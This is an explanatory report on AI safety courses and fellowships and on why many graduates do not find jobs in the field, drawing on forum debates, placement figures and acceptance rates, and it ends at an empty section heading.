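# AI safety training programmes that do not lead to jobs: the critique, the evidence and the advice

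## What critics say about AI safety courses and fellowships

Many people who want to work on AI safety take a course, then a bootcamp or fellowship, then another, without getting a job in the field or producing their own research. Critics say the training system encourages this. They have argued this mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites where people in the field advertise programmes and trade career advice.

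AI safety is the work of reducing the risk that advanced AI causes serious or catastrophic harm. It includes technical research on AI models and work on policy and governance. The field also needs what it calls generalists, who work in operations, management, communications and field-building. Newcomers train through online courses, bootcamps, part-time research projects and fellowships. A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer does research or policy work under a mentor. Critics contrast such training with direct work, which is paid or unpaid work that itself aims to reduce AI risk.

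### The usual sequence

Most newcomers begin with an introductory course. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) For each session, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others and a facilitator for a two-hour video call. They receive a digital certificate, and BlueDot hopes they will also leave with a view on which threats matter and what to do next. BlueDot recommends taking this course before its others.

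People aiming at technical research may then apply to a bootcamp such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. It teaches machine-learning engineering to around 30 people in London over four to five weeks, and ran most recently in October and November 2026. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Participants build and train a small language model, learn to evaluate models, and finish with a one-week research project, which is the main work they have to show afterwards.

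SPAR offers part-time research under a mentor, for 5 to 20 hours a week, and does not require research experience. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a remote, three-month programme ending in a "Demo Day" that AI safety organisations attend. Under its spring 2025 terms, SPAR did not pay mentors or participants, though it funded computing for some projects. Participants leave with a piece of joint research. SPAR reports that some have published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and some have found jobs in AI safety.

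The full-time fellowships are better paid. MATS, in Berkeley and London, gives fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget, and matches them with mentors at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Fellows work 40 hours a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. They leave with a research project that is often publishable, and MATS counts more than 215 publications in four years. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS said that over 80% of fellows receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows on an extension are doing paid research, and it is unclear whether to count them as employed or still in training.

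Doing one programme of each kind back to back would take about 35 weeks if the course is part-time, and only the last 12 weeks would come with a stipend. The wait between applying and starting adds to that. ARENA closed applications 12 weeks before its latest round began, and MATS closed its winter 2027 applications more than four months before the start.

Nobody has to follow this order, but people in the field do picture the programmes as stages. In late August 2026 a writer who posts as CalEA published a "readiness grid" on the EA Forum, in *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*. Its columns are technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work. Its rows are four stages:

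- Stage 0, "do something now", has no entry requirement and includes hackathons, reading groups and writing in public.
- Stage 1, "foundations", includes BlueDot's courses.
- Stage 2, a first mentored project, includes SPAR and ARENA.
- Stage 3, "frontier", includes MATS and the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

"Real jobs" appear once in CalEA's grid, in the top row. CalEA filled in the grid with help from the AI model Claude and called the placements "somewhat vibes based". The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* also sorts programmes into levels, with SPAR as "a default entry point".

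One commenter on CalEA's post called it "wild" to put SPAR and AI Safety Camp, another part-time programme, in the same category as the fellowship ERA. The commenter would separate part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid fellowships, and both from a more elite tier. This affects who counts as stuck, because someone who goes from SPAR to ERA has repeated a stage on CalEA's grid but moved up under the commenter's scheme.

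### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint about training contains four claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. People take one programme after another.
2. Many finish without getting a job in AI safety.
3. Many finish without producing independent research.
4. The programmes, and the career advice around them, encourage this.

Critics worry about people "cycling through programmes", which means repeating them without getting a job or producing independent research. Repetition alone does no obvious harm if a researcher takes three fellowships and then joins a laboratory, and an operations manager can be hired without ever writing a paper. If the field has few jobs, many people will also finish programmes without one, even when every organiser and adviser has been candid with them.

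The programmes' own material gives some evidence that they encourage participants to go on to further training. ARENA's call for applicants lists alumni who went on to other fellowships (MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal) alongside alumni who became engineers at AI safety organisations. Entry to a harder programme is a reasonable result for a five-week bootcamp, but it means ARENA can record a success while the participant is still in training.

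Rejection letters also steer applicants towards more training. CalEA collected letters from 20 organisations and used Claude to look for common traits. Almost all included advice to reapply next time, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. For applicants who have already taken BlueDot's courses, CalEA wrote, this may "feel like you're stuck at the starting gate". But the letters also often included advice to publish work or write in public.

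### Podar's criticism and the replies

The fullest criticism of the career advice, and one of the older ones, comes from Heramb Podar, who has worked on AI policy. In an EA Forum post published no later than September 2024, Podar wrote that the movement does "a terrible job of communicating" how hard it is to find work in AI safety. As a result, Podar argued, newcomers rely too much on the movement's own resources and form unrealistic expectations.

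Podar wanted a different measure of success for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and for community builders, who run local and university groups. In Podar's view, they should get more credit when someone "went on to do an internship and publish a paper" than when someone has read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, and enjoyed a hackathon. Podar argued that rewarding the reading and the hackathon teaches newcomers to impress community builders and produces "a lot of movement with little impactful progress". However, an internship is another temporary position, and counting papers favours researchers over generalists. The measure would at least show whether people did anything after the introductory course. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 post, describes a similar incentive for organisations, which find it easier to report another cohort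 of thirty than one person who stayed effective for five years.

Podar also asked organisations to state applicants' odds in their advertisements, for instance that 10 out of 300 got in. At least one organiser now does something close to this. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives the organiser's estimated acceptance rate in its title and includes a calculator for deciding whether applying is worth the time.

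A commenter agreed that hiring was hard but expected it to change fast, because more funding and a surplus of talent would lead people to found new organisations. The commenter also thought the risk to most individuals was low, since time spent on technical training is "probably not time completely wasted for the industry at large". Another commenter doubted that hiring would change fast, predicting that organisations would find growth "slow and painful", mostly regardless of funding. The first commenter answered that the growth would come from new organisations, not bigger ones, and the second replied that well-functioning new organisations are hard to build too.

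So far, the pessimist's view of hiring looks more accurate. People writing in 2026 still describe the difficulty Podar described, though a handful of posts cannot show how much hiring has grown. The point about industry is sound but narrow, since the commenter who made it thought it applied mainly to machine learning, and much less, if at all, to people training for policy, governance, strategy or field-building. The same commenter suggested being slower to recommend AI safety to anyone who would be in financial difficulty after months without income.

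### "None; go do stuff instead"

Joe Rogero addressed newcomers directly, whereas Podar blamed advisers and community builders. Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and also facilitates BlueDot courses and gives advising calls. In *We do not live by course alone*, Rogero (2026) reported that one of the most common questions on those calls is which course to take next, and that the answer is often "None; go do stuff instead". The typical caller has read a book on AI risk, taken BlueDot's course and another from the Center for AI Safety, and now wonders whether to do ARENA or apply to MATS.

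Rogero advises such people to apply to MATS if it suits them, then start at once on something that needs no admission, such as writing to an elected representative, or picking a narrow open problem and setting a deadline "measured in weeks, not months". Rogero's example to follow is a policy memo on using open-source intelligence (publicly available information) to help enforce the EU's AI Act. The memo took its author about a month of part-time work. Rogero says a finished piece like this also helps with later applications because it is proof of initiative. *Stop applying and get to work*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, had already given much the same advice.

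The memo began as the final project of an AI safety course, so the example is stronger evidence against courses that end without a product than against courses in general. Rogero's sample is also skewed, because people who have found work have little reason to book a call about what to do next.

A commenter with 22 years in the technology industry objected that many people lack the time and money for independent work. The commenter also argued that a few organisations control the funding and the opportunities, so work they have not endorsed goes unread. Rogero conceded the point about time, and advised people who are only scraping by not to force themselves. Rogero disagreed about gatekeeping, having seen "many good people make changes happen" through work in their own time. The commenter asked for the name of one outsider who had changed how the field distributes its money and opportunities.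 That is much harder than getting hired, and neither offered evidence on how often independent work leads to a job.

### First-person accounts

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is by Emily Marais, a freelance web designer who became worried about AI in late 2025. She closely followed the advice she received. She took an introductory course on effective altruism, booked calls with two career advice services, completed a short BlueDot course and applied for *AGI Strategy*. She also volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning one's events page and rebuilding the other's website. After six months of treating her paid work "like a side project", she had promising leads but no contract.

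Marais's case does not fit Rogero's diagnosis, because she was already doing direct work, unpaid, and had finished products to point to. She complains that generalists must go through so much to prove their commitment. She also worries that organisations can take advantage of newcomers, who must work unpaid before anyone will hire them and are expected to make sacrifices for the cause. One commenter argued that if demand for generalists were really huge, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, suggested that candidates should "clearly demonstrate success" in the kind of work they want, which usually does not mean writing in public. Mark Aiken, who was taking BlueDot courses and other bootcamps, had met mid-career and senior people who could not find a way into the field after their first courses and fellowships.

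*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) is an anonymous account by a former software developer in Canada who prepared through a university instead. The writer took a master's degree popular with people in AI policy and wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises. The writer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that had vacancies. None offered an interview. People in the field had called the writer "super-qualified", the kind of encouragement Podar complained of. In the writer's view, there were few jobs and employers could choose people who had already worked in government or AI governance.

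Another writer, quoted in the comments on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, spent six months "floundering" and "applied to fellowship after fellowship without success". This describes repeated applications, which are easy to confuse with repeated training. Someone can be stuck for a year without attending a fellowship, and would not appear in a count of people who took several programmes.

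The same behaviour can also end well. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes its writer applying to every open fellowship, collecting several rejections and getting into MATS, which "went great". People choose whether to post such stories, and nobody knows how many others had either experience and wrote nothing. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on more people, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience who described entering the field as their most complicated career change, but 13 is still too few to give a rate. These accounts show that capable people do get stuck, sometimes after doing what advisers told them to do, but they don't show how common this is. The postmortem acknowledges this and advises anyone considering the same switch to look for a good survey of people who have tried it.

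## Why people finish programmes and are not hired

### More fellows than new jobs

If the usual estimates are right, about twice as many people will finish an AI safety research fellowship in 2026 as worked full time in the whole field a year earlier. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, puts the year's research fellows at 2,000 to 2,500. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them technical. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.)

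Neither number is reliable. Kairos, which runs SPAR, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace and several programmes, published the same range for fellows at about the same time, so this is probably one estimate repeated. The range also seems to count places rather than people, so someone who did SPAR in spring and MATS in summer would be counted twice. At least 13 people have gone directly between those two programmes. Some fellows are also students who go back to their degrees and don't need a job yet.

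The headcount is probably too low. It leaves out researchers who spend part of their time on AI safety, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, thinks even 1,400 is too low. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. Żurek found no reliable count for 2026 and asked for one. Even if Kidd's highest figure is right, one year's fellows would equal half the workforce.

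For someone looking for work, the number of new jobs matters more than the size of the field. The field had an estimated 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, according to the 2025 analysis, so it added roughly 230 a year up to 2025. Hiring has probably sped up since, and people who leave also create vacancies. But the field would need about ten times those 230 openings each year to employ every fellow.

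### Getting in

Most applicants never reach a fellowship. By Kidd's figures, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 7 mentors and 31 fellows, so a 33% acceptance rate implies about a hundred applicants. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors and 120 fellows. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records 2,203 applications and 126 offers for 2026, an offer rate of 5.7%.

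Getting in was probably no easier in 2026 than in 2025, despite the higher reported acceptance rate. The 2025 figure of 4.3% includes people who left their applications unfinished, while the 2026 figure appears to count only completed applications. Without the unfinished applications, the 2025 rate was about 7%.

By contrast, an organiser at Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, guesses that acceptance rates across programmes have stayed about the same for roughly two years, because programmes added places as interest grew. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Pivotal (2026) gives its own acceptance rate as typically around 3%, and that of similar programmes as 1% to 5%.

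Both accounts can be true. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) shows that completed applications varied between 878 and 1,454 over four cohorts with no clear trend, then rose to 2,210 in summer 2026. So most of the fall at MATS probably came before the period the Pivotal organiser had in mind. A low rate also doesn't always mean a shortage of places. Żurek reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for.

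Some of the applicants turned away were good enough. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, and MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Any of those 63 who never got a place were near misses, rejected just below the admission threshold.

The admissions threshold is imprecise. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings and found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. The comparison covers only people who were admitted, which weakens any such correlation. Still, it gives little reason to think that applicants just above the threshold were better than those just below it.

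It is also unclear whether tougher competition has produced better fellows. Kidd has said that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentor ratings, have consistently risen. In the MATS analysis, average ratings were almost flat over four cohorts, at 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10, though Kidd may also have been thinking of earlier cohorts. A commenter who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought the typical fellow had become worse and said half of them could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed that and said that most mentors now want people who can do machine-learning research, and that these mentors care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. A fellow can therefore satisfy a mentor and still lack the background that some employers look for.

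### Why employers want people who need no supervision

The most detailed account of hiring is John Teichman's report for MATS. Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The report summarises impressions and does not count how many interviewees held each view, and fewer of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also has an interest in the result, since Teichman concludes that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring. The explanation runs as follows:

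1. Few senior researchers can supervise others, and each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops.
2. Organisations therefore cannot train many juniors, even when they have money for salaries. They hire people who can work alone and contribute at once.
3. A bad hire would use up supervision they cannot spare, so they want strong evidence before making an offer.
4. The best evidence is having worked with the candidate, or a recommendation from someone whose judgement they already trust. Interviewees gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications.

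Someone who has only taken courses has none of this evidence. A fellowship supplies some, because the mentor can vouch for the fellow. But interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. A second fellowship is then a sensible way to get a longer record and another reference. Some of what critics call cycling through programmes may be a reasonable response to how employers choose.

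The same preference also affects admission. In the MATS analysis, references from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference. This puts newcomers with no contacts in the field at a disadvantage when they apply, although the programme might help them make those contacts.

Interviewees suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering independence, speed and judgement about which research is worth doing. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but leave less time for research.

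Applicants are also turned down for reasons other than supervision. Some large organisations had room for more people but could not get internal approval to hire them. When the leading AI companies need people to build safety methods into their products, they tend to choose their existing engineers, who already know the systems. Candidates for governance jobs often had technical knowledge but knew little about how government works. Interviewees thought a placement in a government office would help these candidates more than a policy project completed alone.

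AI tools are making things harder for junior staff. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and fix badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that others must rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. At the time, technical organisations still preferred people who could quickly run experiments in established lines of research. But most expected AI to take on more of that work, and people who devise new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. Newcomers who train mainly to run other people's experiments are preparing for work that these employers expect to need fewer people.

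It is unclear how well the interviewees can forecast demand. When a commenter asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had come true, Teichman said nobody had formally checked.

### Research training and non-research jobs

Christopher Clay, who spent six months applying to fellowships, thinks the programmes train people for the wrong jobs. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Three were for people who did not want to do research, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

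Clay argues that fellowships select people for research skill and that those who get in are the most likely to stay in the field, so former research fellows come to dominate the pool of candidates for every kind of job. Employers then treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, even for management posts. Someone who would have been outstanding in government or advocacy work but narrowly misses a research fellowship may conclude that there is no way into the field. Clay based this argument on about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, and said there is hardly any good data on what the field needs.

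In one example, Clay compared a researcher who had done MATS and later become a research manager with a business-school graduate who had managed people at a technology company. A commenter with long hiring experience objected that they would choose the researcher, because a researcher can learn to manage but a manager will struggle to learn enough to set technical priorities. Clay replied, "You've changed my mind". The objection is convincing for jobs managing researchers, but it doesn't apply to jobs running events or handling the press.

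Kairos and Constellation make a similar case from the employers' side. They say that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research openings draw hundreds of applications, of which often only zero to five come from people who meet the core requirements. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

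Kairos and Constellation define "qualified" as having general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. That knowledge is hard to get from outside the field, and they estimate that only about 300 people will finish a non-research fellowship in 2026. They think experienced outsiders can fill finance, legal and similar posts, but that knowledge of the field matters more in jobs such as programme management. Kidd agrees that many operations jobs need neither specialist knowledge nor deep commitment. The problem for applicants to these jobs is competition, and Kidd says MATS hires about 2% of those who apply for its own.

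Commenters on Żurek's review doubted its claim that there were close to no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. Żurek answered one of them that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common job title or professional community. Another commenter was not persuaded, saying that tens of thousands of people do such work in the environmental, labour and religious movements, among others, and suggested that employers might not be looking in the right places.

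Kairos and Constellation announced their response, the Generator Residency, alongside their argument. The first residency ran from June to August 2026, with 15 to 30 places planned. Residents propose a project, such as a conference or a recruiting service for small organisations, and carry it out with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within a year, so the result won't be known until 2027. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, but both it and the residency are small compared with the research programmes.

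People with experience in another career also struggle to get hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews that included 18 experienced professionals changing careers and seven organisation leaders or recruiters. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but could not find anyone who would say what kind of project would count. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that tested whether candidates knew the community's events, programmes and vocabulary. Seven of the career changers could no longer see themselves continuing.

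Employers had reasons for caution. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Others had met candidates who could not discuss the experience on their CVs. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single post. Screening for familiar credentials is a quick way to shorten such a list, but it favours people who have already been through the programmes. Marais has watched experienced professionals spend months learning, networking and volunteering, then leave for other sectors. She wonders whether the system selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty.

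### What rejected applicants hear

The letters CalEA collected suggest that many organisations send every rejected applicant the same advice, so applicants often can't learn from the decision what to do next. CalEA wanted organisations to write differently to people who narrowly missed out, people who need more training and people who applied to the wrong kind of programme.

A few organisations already tailor their rejection letters to the applicant. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Lateral Workshop tells its strongest rejected applicants that they came close. CalEA praised Constellation for explaining what successful applicants had done and for giving different advice to people at different stages. The letter's lead author replied in the comments, asked for further suggestions and promised to read them.

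Programmes can improve their rejection letters more easily than they can personalise them. Another commenter pointed out that detailed feedback takes staff time and can carry legal risk, and suggested giving individual comments only to applicants who reach the final rounds. Żurek proposed that programmes let applicants whom another programme had narrowly rejected skip the first round. CalEA liked the idea of passing candidates on, but doubted that organisations would have the time or trust one another's judgement enough. Even perfect letters would mostly move people from one application process to another. However, MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that they did better than newcomers.

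### Money, mentors or the ability to grow

People in AI safety disagree about why the field does not create more jobs. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an older LessWrong post, argued that existing organisations and training programmes were turning away excellent people, and proposed founding more organisations.

*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, an EA Forum thread from February 2026, asked why organisations with plenty of money did not hire more of the strong candidates who applied. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board answered that good credentials often don't match the particular job, and that organisations lack the management capacity to take on more people. The writer objected that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic had hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. The writer also asked why, if management was the obstacle,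 funders did not pay for more managers and better training.

Part of the reason may be that funders are also short of people. Żurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says it is harder for the organisation to find and assess things to fund than to direct money to them. Kidd likewise says a shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits growth. An organisation may therefore go without money that a funder would be willing to give it.

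The shortage of mentors that Teichman describes seems to be more a shortage of absorption capacity, the number of newcomers that organisations can hire and supervise in a given period. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS expected to accept 80 fellows, but 87 prospective mentors together asked for 223. Many researchers were therefore willing to supervise someone for a few months while MATS paid the stipend and organised the programme. Employing that person afterwards is a longer commitment, and the employer has to find the salary and provide the management.

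Better data could settle much of this. If money is the main limit, organisations that receive large grants should quickly fill new posts from the applicants they already have. If supervision is the limit, they will leave senior posts open and hire few juniors, but should hire several more juniors after each senior researcher arrives. If organisations have both money and senior researchers and still don't grow, the obstacles are more likely to be management, operations or internal rules.

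Testing this would require organisations to publish how many posts they could fund, how long each stayed open, how many applicants met the requirements, and why they made no offer. Żurek found almost nothing public on what governance organisations need, and no systematic evidence on whether the field is short of founders. Programmes could help by tracking the applicants they narrowly rejected, as well as their alumni, for a few years. If many of those applicants do good work elsewhere, the field is turning away people it could use.

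## What the placement figures show and how organisers reply

### How many fellows take a second fellowship

About one in nine people who do a well-known AI safety fellowship go on to do another. The figure comes from Clay's analysis of 647 LinkedIn profiles, published in about January 2026. It covered nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones he thought could lead straight to a job. Altogether, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The table gives the five programmes with the most profiles. GovAI's fellowship is in AI governance, and Talos trains people for AI policy work.

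| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Eighty people had done another fellowship before and 72 had done one after. Those add up to 152, so at least 13 of the 139 had done one both before and after, for a total of three or more fellowships each.

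ERA alumni were about three times as likely as MATS alumni to do another fellowship afterwards. This surprised Clay, because ERA is about as competitive as most of the other fellowships, and he concluded that it works as a feeder for them. Some of the people who do several fellowships are clearly progressing. Clay's count of other fellowships includes SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, and he found 29 direct moves between those three and MATS, most of which were probably people moving to a more advanced programme.

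Clay wrote that a second fellowship for over 10% of alumni "doesn't feel enormously efficient". A commenter replied that a fellowship pays for a career change and provides a mentor, and that some people need six months while others need three. Kidd said that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate. Both replies are consistent with what employers told Teichman, that three months is too short to judge a researcher. Another commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the stipend and would be better off with a grant.

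The figures probably understate repetition. Clay could only find people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni, and people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes. Some of the 647 were still in their fellowship and had not had time to do another. The biggest gap is that the figures leave out everyone who never got into a late-stage fellowship, including Rogero's typical callers, who have only taken courses. So although most fellows do not do one fellowship after another, nobody knows how many newcomers keep taking courses.

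Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and told a commenter that he had no formal definition of AI safety work. He estimated that around 30 people were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Clay found fewer than half of them, and his 80% figure may be too high because people who have left the field have less reason to mention MATS on a profile.

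### What lies behind the published rates

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined how 17 programmes reported their results in 2026. She used AI to search for the figures, then checked each one against the live page. Of the 17 programmes:

- none published a comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants
- none set its measures of success before a cohort began
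- one published a full cost per outcome
- two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures
- two printed caveats next to the headline figure

BlueDot says that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months", but it does not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain how it counted them. It was more open in *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, for which staff looked up the later careers of the people they had accepted rather than relying on whoever answered a survey. They also estimated that 18 of the 342 people offered a place were already working on AI safety, so readers can subtract them.

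LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, it mentions alumni who do safety research as part of a PhD, so the 90% may include students as well as employees. Talos gives a rate of 70% in a donation appeal and, unlike LASR Labs, includes the count (58 of 83 alumni). Thomas-Walters found no impact report from either organisation.

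MATS publishes more placement data than most programmes. Its 2024 survey covers cohorts only up to summer 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest, though Kidd still quoted it in 2026. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing research independently. The 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, which implies a total of about 157. The true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

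A few of the survey's quotations match what critics describe. One alumnus was doing a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years now" and was starting to doubt whether it was worthwhile.

Only 1.4% of respondents said they worked on capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. A commenter on the EA Forum later cited data that put 10% of MATS alumni in capabilities work and 80% in AI safety. The capabilities figures may differ because the later data cover different cohorts, or because people who leave AI safety tend not to answer surveys about it.

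MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound. It does not give a usable placement rate. The text puts 50% to 80% or more of respondents at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, while the table puts 83% to 100% there. Across all cohorts, the table lists about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier AI companies. At least three quarters of respondents would have to be in both groups, so either the question allowed several answers or somebody made a mistake in processing the responses.

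ARENA surveys its participants on the last day, which is too early to learn much about jobs. Of the 26 who finished in June 2026, six had full-time AI safety jobs, and ARENA acknowledges that all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them because they attended ARENA. The organisers call these two "counterfactual placements", though neither person had yet been hired. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. In the previous round, ARENA reported that four of 29 participants were in hiring processes at the end, one of them because of the course. In the round before that, ARENA counted four people with confirmed offers.

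The evidence that ARENA helps people learn faster is better. Participants in the latest round guessed that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material from the five-week course on their own. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

The nearest thing to a placement figure for SPAR comes from its parent organisation, Kairos, which says it identified around 80 people in a "shallow retrospective" who got full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. That is the number of people who got jobs, though Thomas-Walters describes it as the number studied. Kairos says it trained more than 1,000 people in just under two years, which would make the rate about 8%. Dividing instead by the 600 people it reported training in its first year, who have had longer to find work, would give about 13%. Both rates are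 rough because Kairos counted only the people it could identify and some participants are still students.

Adding up the programmes' figures would overstate the total, because two programmes can count the same person's job as a success. On Clay's data, this could affect about a fifth of fellows.

### Outside assessments

Thomas-Walters noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to publish the least detail. BlueDot has raised $35 million, whereas AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

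Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants from three camps for its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. It identified those who did more AI safety research afterwards and judged whether each would have succeeded without the camp. This goes further than counting placements, but the judgements are still guesses. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and might not have needed the camp.

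Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the investigations. In his view, a funder that employs many of the best AI safety grantmakers may judge impact better than an outsider. He also said that near-term measures can mislead because people in the field disagree about whether even well-known safety methods do good or harm.

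Other commenters objected. One argued that a grantmaker picks the best available grants, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Another pointed out that applicants and smaller donors can't use an unpublished analysis. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be even better and said he would fund one if he had no conflict of interest. His point about expertise applies to judging whether research reduces AI risk, but finding out whether alumni have jobs takes much less expertise.

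### Would it have happened anyway?

Even an accurate placement rate can't show counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have entered the field anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Otherwise the programme has "moved a person around rather than adding one".

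Programmes have mostly relied on asking participants whether they would have made the same progress without them. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers hides how many people chose "probably". Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without help. That is plausible, but motivation alone would not have given them a mentor. Kidd has described the alternative to MATS as moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers your emails.

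Clay also wanted to know how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, called this "The Golden Egg" and asked for collaborators. Thomas-Walters wrote that nobody seemed to have taken this up since January 2024, but Clay's post came out about two years after that, so people have had only months to respond.

There is even less evidence on whether employers would otherwise have found someone equally good. The closest Thomas-Walters found was a description by 80,000 Hours of 15 headhunting cases in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. The answer probably varies by job. If Żurek's estimate of the number of research fellows is right, an employer hiring a junior researcher will usually have other good candidates.

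A programme's value to the field also depends on how it helps participants. In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with providing a reference from their mentor. Better skills can make the field more productive. A stronger CV or a reference may only help one applicant beat another, although it can also help the employer make a better choice.

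Kidd's main reply is that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and doesn't aim to be the deciding factor in every job. He argued that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option. Thomas-Walters agreed that speed has value and suggested measuring how long fellows and rejected applicants each take to get a first job. Kidd's own figures on speed cover publications. In them, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. MATS could be speeding up careers by a similar amount, but these figures don't measure that.

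Another commenter said that programmes save employers the work of finding and assessing candidates, and that this should count as impact too. Thomas-Walters called it "a real service" that would be worth something even if no programme had changed who entered the field. She suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. For each hire, they could also say who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the person hired had not applied.

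### Comparing fellows with near misses

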